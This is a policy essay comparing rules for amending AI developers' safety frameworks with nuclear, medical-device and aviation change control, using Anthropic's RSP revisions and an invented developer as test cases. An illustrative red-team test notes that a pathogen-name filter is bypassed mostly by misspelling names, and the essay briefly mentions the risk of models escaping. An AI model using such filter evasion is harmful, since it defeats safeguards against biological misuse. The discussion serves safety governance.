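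Trahan also has competition within her party. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a testing and auditing bill with its own floor. He and Republican Nathaniel Moran have also introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful AI systems. The act's maximum penalties would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

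Lieu and Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not have covered the attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, and the attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make Commerce's emergency orders the only federal way to stop a model over an imminent catastrophe. Congress would have to reconcile the two before passing both.

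Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the House might vote on a combined AI package in December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

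With their new majorities, Democrats could pass a stronger version in the House, but they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required in the Senate. President Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain.

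## Which amendment rules could allow revision and limit weakening?

Under the FRONTIER Act, as under the three state laws, a developer could weaken its safety framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. Regulators of nuclear plants, medical devices and aircraft generally also let a company make some changes to its safety plans on its own, but they require official consent for others.

### Nuclear power

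Every American nuclear plant needs a radiological emergency plan that covers, for example, how staff will classify an accident and warn the authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the original plan. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), the plant's operator may then change the plan without the NRC's approval, unless the change would reduce the plan's effectiveness. According to NRC slides, effectiveness depends on "emergency planning functions", the capabilities and resources a plant needs to prepare for and respond to an emergency. A change reduces the plan's effectiveness if it leaves the operator less able to perform one of these functions.

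The eCFR's *§ 53.1565 Evaluating changes to programs included in licensing-basis information* sets the same test for a newer class of reactor licences. Before changing the plan without NRC approval, the operator must write an analysis showing that the change does not reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets federal minimum requirements. It must send the NRC a summary within 30 days after the change takes effect. If the change would reduce effectiveness, the operator must first apply to amend its licence, explaining why it wants the change and why the plan would still meet the minimum requirements.

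The NRC can therefore approve a weaker plan. Suppose a plant keeps 12 emergency staff on call and the legal minimum is 8. The operator could raise the number to 14 without approval. It would need approval to cut the number to 10, which the NRC could give. The NRC could not approve a cut to 7 without exempting the plant from its regulations.

For quality assurance programmes, the same section instead tests whether a change reduces the operator's "commitments". It lists six kinds of change that do not count as reductions, such as adopting a newer standard that the NRC has approved. An operator that wants to reduce a commitment must ask the NRC first, but may go ahead if it gets no reply within 60 days. The choice between the two tests would matter for AI, because if Larkfield, the imaginary developer from earlier, replaced a promised filter with a better one, it would reduce a commitment without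 reducing effectiveness.

A third rule, eCFR's *§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers changes to the plant and its procedures. The operator needs a licence amendment if a change has any of eight listed effects, including more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the possibility of a new type of accident, and a departure from the approved method of calculating safety. The restriction on methods stops an operator from switching to a calculation that gives a more convenient answer, but it allows a new method if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has approved it for that use.

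The commissioners deliberately relaxed the older rule, which depended on whether a risk might increase at all. In 1998 they told their staff to allow "minimal" increases, according to the NRC (1999). When the staff drafted the new rule, an advisory committee warned them against reintroducing a "zero increase" constraint through the restriction on methods. The committee's letter, which the NRC published, also quotes draft guidance that treated the loss of redundancy or diversity as more than minimal, so an operator could not remove a backup system merely because the main one was working.

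The comparison with AI is imperfect for several reasons. The NRC has approved a starting version of each plan, but no American official has approved a frontier developer's framework. California's law does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Engineers can estimate how often a reactor core would be damaged, but nobody has a comparable estimate for an AI catastrophe. And a reactor changes little from year to year, while developers keep building stronger models, so a filter that was adequate in March may be inadequate for September's model even if the framework has not changed. The nuclear rule's wording is still useful for this last problem, because it requires operators to "maintain the effectiveness" of their plans as well as follow them.

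The NRC now wants to relax these rules. Its July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would apply the effectiveness test only to the most important parts of an emergency plan, such as classifying an accident, notifying the authorities and having enough staff. Changes to other parts would only have to keep the plan in compliance with the regulations. A legislature could do something similar for AI by protecting a few essential promises and leaving developers free to change the rest.

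The NRC would also stop requiring operators to have their emergency programmes reviewed by people who do not run them, because it considers these reviews redundant given its own inspections. California has no such inspectors for AI, so that reasoning would not apply there. The public could comment on the NRC's proposal until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

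### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a problem closer to that of AI developers. Companies that sell medical AI want to retrain it often, and filing a new application for every significant update would be slow. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It may then make those changes without a new application if they pass the tests.

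Suppose a company sells software that finds bleeding in brain scans. Its plan allows retraining for new scanners if the updated software still finds at least 95 percent of the bleeds in a fixed set of scans. An update that finds 96 percent can go to hospitals immediately, but one that finds 93 percent cannot. The company agreed to the pass mark before it knew the result, so it can't choose a lower one afterwards.

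A developer could write part of its safety framework in the same way, by stating in advance what evidence would justify dropping a particular filter. This works for changes that the company can foresee and measure. The brain software has a defined purpose, and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and nobody can use the worst outcomes as test data. Anthropic also did not foresee in 2023 that its biology tests would stay ambiguous, so it could not have written a sensible plan for that.

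### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises aircraft makers' own employees to do much of the work of certifying new aircraft. Boeing's 737 MAX shows how this can fail when a company changes a design after officials first look at it.

Boeing fitted the aircraft with software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered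 the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Commercial pressure on the employees who did the checking was part of the problem. A House committee's 2020 investigation cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. Congress later required that, before delegating certain decisions on critical design features, the FAA check a company's assumptions about how pilots would react.

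Delegation is safer in aviation than in AI. The FAA had detailed standards, its own engineers and the power to ground the aircraft, which it used after the second crash. Accident investigators could also recover flight recorders and find the cause. A weakened AI safeguard might cause no visible accident for years and then contribute to a very large one. The 737 MAX still offers a lesson for AI about how changes are classified. Its approval process was elaborate, but engineers who should have reassessed the stronger MCAS did not know that it had changed.

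### Six possible rules

A legislature could combine several of the rules in the table. The periods of time are examples.

| Rule | Who decides | Speed | Main cost | Likely way of gaming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a reason afterwards | Developer | Immediate | A few pages of writing | Give a vague reason, or call the change immaterial |
| Give 60 days' notice | Developer | 60 days | Useful changes wait as well | File notices for changes it may never make, to keep its options open |
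| Obtain a published independent review | Developer, after the review | One to three months | Reviewers' time and access to internal data | Choose a friendly reviewer, or ask a narrow question |
| Get approval for weakening only | Regulator for weakening; developer for everything else | Immediate, or months for weakening | Expert officials | Label a weakening as neutral, or split it into small steps |
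| Stay above a legal floor | Legislature or agency sets the floor; developer decides above it | Immediate above the floor | Writing the floor and keeping it current | Cut every promise down to the floor |
| Allow emergency changes for 45 days | Developer, which must inform the regulator | Immediate | Extra risk while the change lasts | Declare one emergency after another |

Requiring approval to weaken a promise would also give Larkfield another reason to promise nothing beyond what the law requires. A legislature could reduce this problem by letting developers label new promises as trials that lapse after a year unless renewed. It could also require approval only for changes to a short list of essential safeguards, much as the NRC proposes for emergency plans.

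### Two changes, six rules

Two very different changes can serve as tests of these rules. The first came in February 2026, when Anthropic removed its commitment to hold back dangerous models regardless of what competitors did. This test assumes that each rule was law at the time and covered the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic treats as voluntary.

The second example is invented. Larkfield's framework requires a filter that blocks any request naming one of 40 pathogens. The company has since added a much better filter that recognises dangerous requests by their meaning. An independent laboratory tries 2,000 attacks with both filters running, then repeats them with the old filter switched off. The same six attacks succeed both times. With only the old filter running, 97 percent succeed, mostly by misspelling names, so it is also a weak backup. It blocks thousands of legitimate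 requests from biologists every day, so Larkfield wants to remove it.

| Rule | Anthropic's pause commitment | Larkfield's old filter |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a reason afterwards | Neither blocks nor delays removal | Neither blocks nor delays removal |
| Give 60 days' notice | Delays removal until 25 April | Delays removal by 60 days |
| Obtain a published independent review | Delays removal | Delays removal |
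| Get approval for weakening only | Blocks removal unless the regulator consents | Neither, if the law tests effectiveness; delays removal if it tests commitments |
| Stay above a legal floor | Blocks removal only if the floor includes a similar duty | Neither, unless the floor names the filter |
| Allow emergency changes for 45 days | Blocks permanent removal; might allow a suspension | Blocks removal, because nothing is urgent |

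Advance notice is most useful against hasty changes. In the earlier example, Larkfield softened its promise to secure its model weights on a Monday and released the model that Thursday. If 60 days' notice had been required, the old promise would still have applied on Thursday, so the release would have breached it. But the security work needed another four months, so Larkfield could have waited out the notice period and released the model about two months before its weights were secure. Notice would probably have made less difference to Anthropic's rewrite of its framework, because Holden Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite a year before it appeared.

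Anthropic has independence rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, including a warning against those whose success depends entirely on work for AI developers, but it does not apply this review process to amendments. If it had, a reviewer could have questioned the timing of the change. Anthropic concedes in the current RSP that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses alone, "has not yet arisen", so a reviewer might have recommended keeping the promise until it did.

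That concession matters even more under an emergency rule. Anthropic was preparing for a possible future, so it would have had no emergency to declare in February. If a reckless competitor had appeared later, Anthropic could have suspended the promise for 45 days, but it would have had to justify a longer change. An emergency rule is useful only alongside another rule, because a company also needs a way to make permanent changes when nothing is urgent, such as the change Larkfield needs to make to its filter.

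Of the six rules, requiring approval for weakening best separates the two cases, provided that the test is effectiveness. Larkfield could remove its filter immediately and keep the laboratory's report for inspectors, while Anthropic would have had to wait for consent. But an official who disliked AI regulation might have consented within days, or consent might have taken far too long. Under new NRC procedures, contested licence amendments generally follow a schedule of about 12 months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect in under five months in 2026. A regulator could handle that pace only if most amendments did not need its approval and it had enough experts to review the rest. The NRC has been losing such experts. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*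 quotes an NRC commissioner describing those who left as "the very senior, most experienced folks".

A legal minimum would limit what a friendly official could approve. To protect something like Anthropic's old commitment, it would have to require every covered developer to hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate. That would also answer much of Anthropic's argument about competitors, at least those the law covers. The minimum would need to specify the result a developer must achieve, because if it required Larkfield's filter, the company would have to keep blocking biologists until officials rewrote the rule.

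Larkfield could avoid most of these delays with a clause like those in the FDA's plans. Its framework could have stated from the start that Larkfield would remove the old filter once an independent laboratory had run a set number of attacks and found that the filter made no difference. Removing it would then comply with the framework and require no amendment.

### When a framework becomes both stricter and looser

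The two test cases are unusually clear. Many real amendments make some parts of a framework stricter and others looser, and a rule that treats weakening differently needs a way to classify these mixed amendments. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, would not provide one. It defines a material modification as a significant change, including one in how a developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk. That definition covers significant improvements as well as significant weakening, and the developer would have to publish the same kind of justification for either.

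One approach is to add up a revision's effects on each risk. Suppose Larkfield rewrites its framework and estimates that the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe will fall from 4 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, while the chance of a model escaping and causing a catastrophe will rise from 2 in 1,000 to 3.5 in 1,000. The total falls from 6 in 1,000 to 4.5, so the new framework looks stronger. But if the biological risk really falls only to 3 in 1,000, the total rises to 6.5 and the framework is weaker. The result depends on estimates that nobody can make reliably, and Larkfield would be making them itself.

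The opposite approach is to examine each change separately and treat any significant loosening as a weakening, as the NRC does under § 50.59. Larkfield would need approval because of the higher risk of escape, regardless of any changes it had made on biology. This approach is harder to manipulate, but officials would also have to examine sensible exchanges, such as replacing three mediocre safeguards with one good one.

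The test for nuclear emergency plans suggests a compromise. A law could list the main functions of a safety framework, such as recognising dangerous models, preventing misuse, protecting weights, containing models during tests, holding back models that are not safe enough, and informing outsiders. A developer could replace one measure with another within a function, but could not offset a loss in one function with a gain in another, since better reporting, for example, does not stop a dangerous release. Version 3.0 of the RSP would count as a weakening under this rule because Anthropic gave up most of its commitment to hold back unsafe models, even though it promised to tell outsiders more.

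Even within one function, a change can strengthen a framework in one respect and weaken it in another. In May 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to cover less severe damage but require a greater contribution from the model. An official could compare the old and new thresholds by applying both to the same set of hypothetical models.

| What the model can do | Old threshold | New threshold |
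|---|---|---|
| Help significantly, with damage comparable to COVID-19 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Help significantly, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Covered | Not covered |
| Replace a specialist, with damage comparable to COVID-19 | Not covered | Covered |
| Replace a specialist, with damage far beyond COVID-19 | Covered | Covered |

The revision is looser in the second row and stricter in the third. In its changelog, Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". That may be right, and a regulator might well approve the revision. But the comparison shows which models would escape the threshold, so Anthropic would have to explain why those models no longer concern it.

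Officials would need to apply the old and new versions of a framework to the same future models. If they instead compared risk before and after the amendment, a stronger model released in between could make even a stricter framework look weaker. They should also measure small changes against the last version that a regulator approved. Suppose the law ignores any change that increases a risk by less than 5 percent, and Larkfield makes ten changes that each increase it by 4.9 percent. None of them needs approval, but together they raise the risk by about 61 percent (1.049^10 ≈ 1.61).

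Competition should not affect whether a change counts as a weakening. Anthropic argues that its own pause might make the world less safe, which is a reason for a regulator to approve the change. But the change is still a weakening, because Anthropic can release models under the new policy that it would have had to hold back under the old one.

### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Even a test as thorough as the laboratory's 2,000 attacks on Larkfield's filters cannot prove that the old filter makes no difference. It can only show, with 95 percent confidence, that removing the filter would let through fewer than about 1 extra attack in 670 (3 ÷ 2,000). Larkfield could therefore never prove that the removal complied with a law permitting no increase in risk, but if the law permitted an increase of up to 1 in 1,000, about 3,000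 attacks with no extra successes would be enough. This is a practical reason to allow "minimal" increases, as the NRC does for reactors.

If the regulator had to prove that the change would make the model less safe, Larkfield would have a reason to test as little as possible. If it had tried only 20 attacks and found no difference, the old filter might still be stopping as many as 1 attack in 7, but the regulator would have no evidence of that and would lose. Larkfield decides how much to test, so it makes more sense for Larkfield to bear the burden of proof.

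The burden of proof would probably also have determined whether Anthropic kept its pause commitment, because nobody can run an experiment to find out whether a unilateral pause would make the world safer. Anthropic would have kept the commitment if it had to prove that a pause would not make the world safer, and dropped it if the regulator had to prove that a pause would.

Putting the burden on developers could force a company to keep an expensive safeguard long after it had stopped being useful, because biology tests can stay ambiguous for years. That is easier to accept for safeguards against catastrophes than for minor ones, which is another reason to require approval only for changes to the essential promises.

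Developers would still classify most of their own changes, as nuclear operators do, and some would misclassify them, by mistake or on purpose. A law could make misclassification risky by treating a wrongly classified amendment as never having taken effect. Suppose Larkfield classifies a weakening amendment as neutral, releases a model under the new wording, and an auditor discovers the error 200 days later. Larkfield would have been in breach of its old framework since the release. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day, it could owe $200 million, as much as it stood to gain from releasing early in the previous example.
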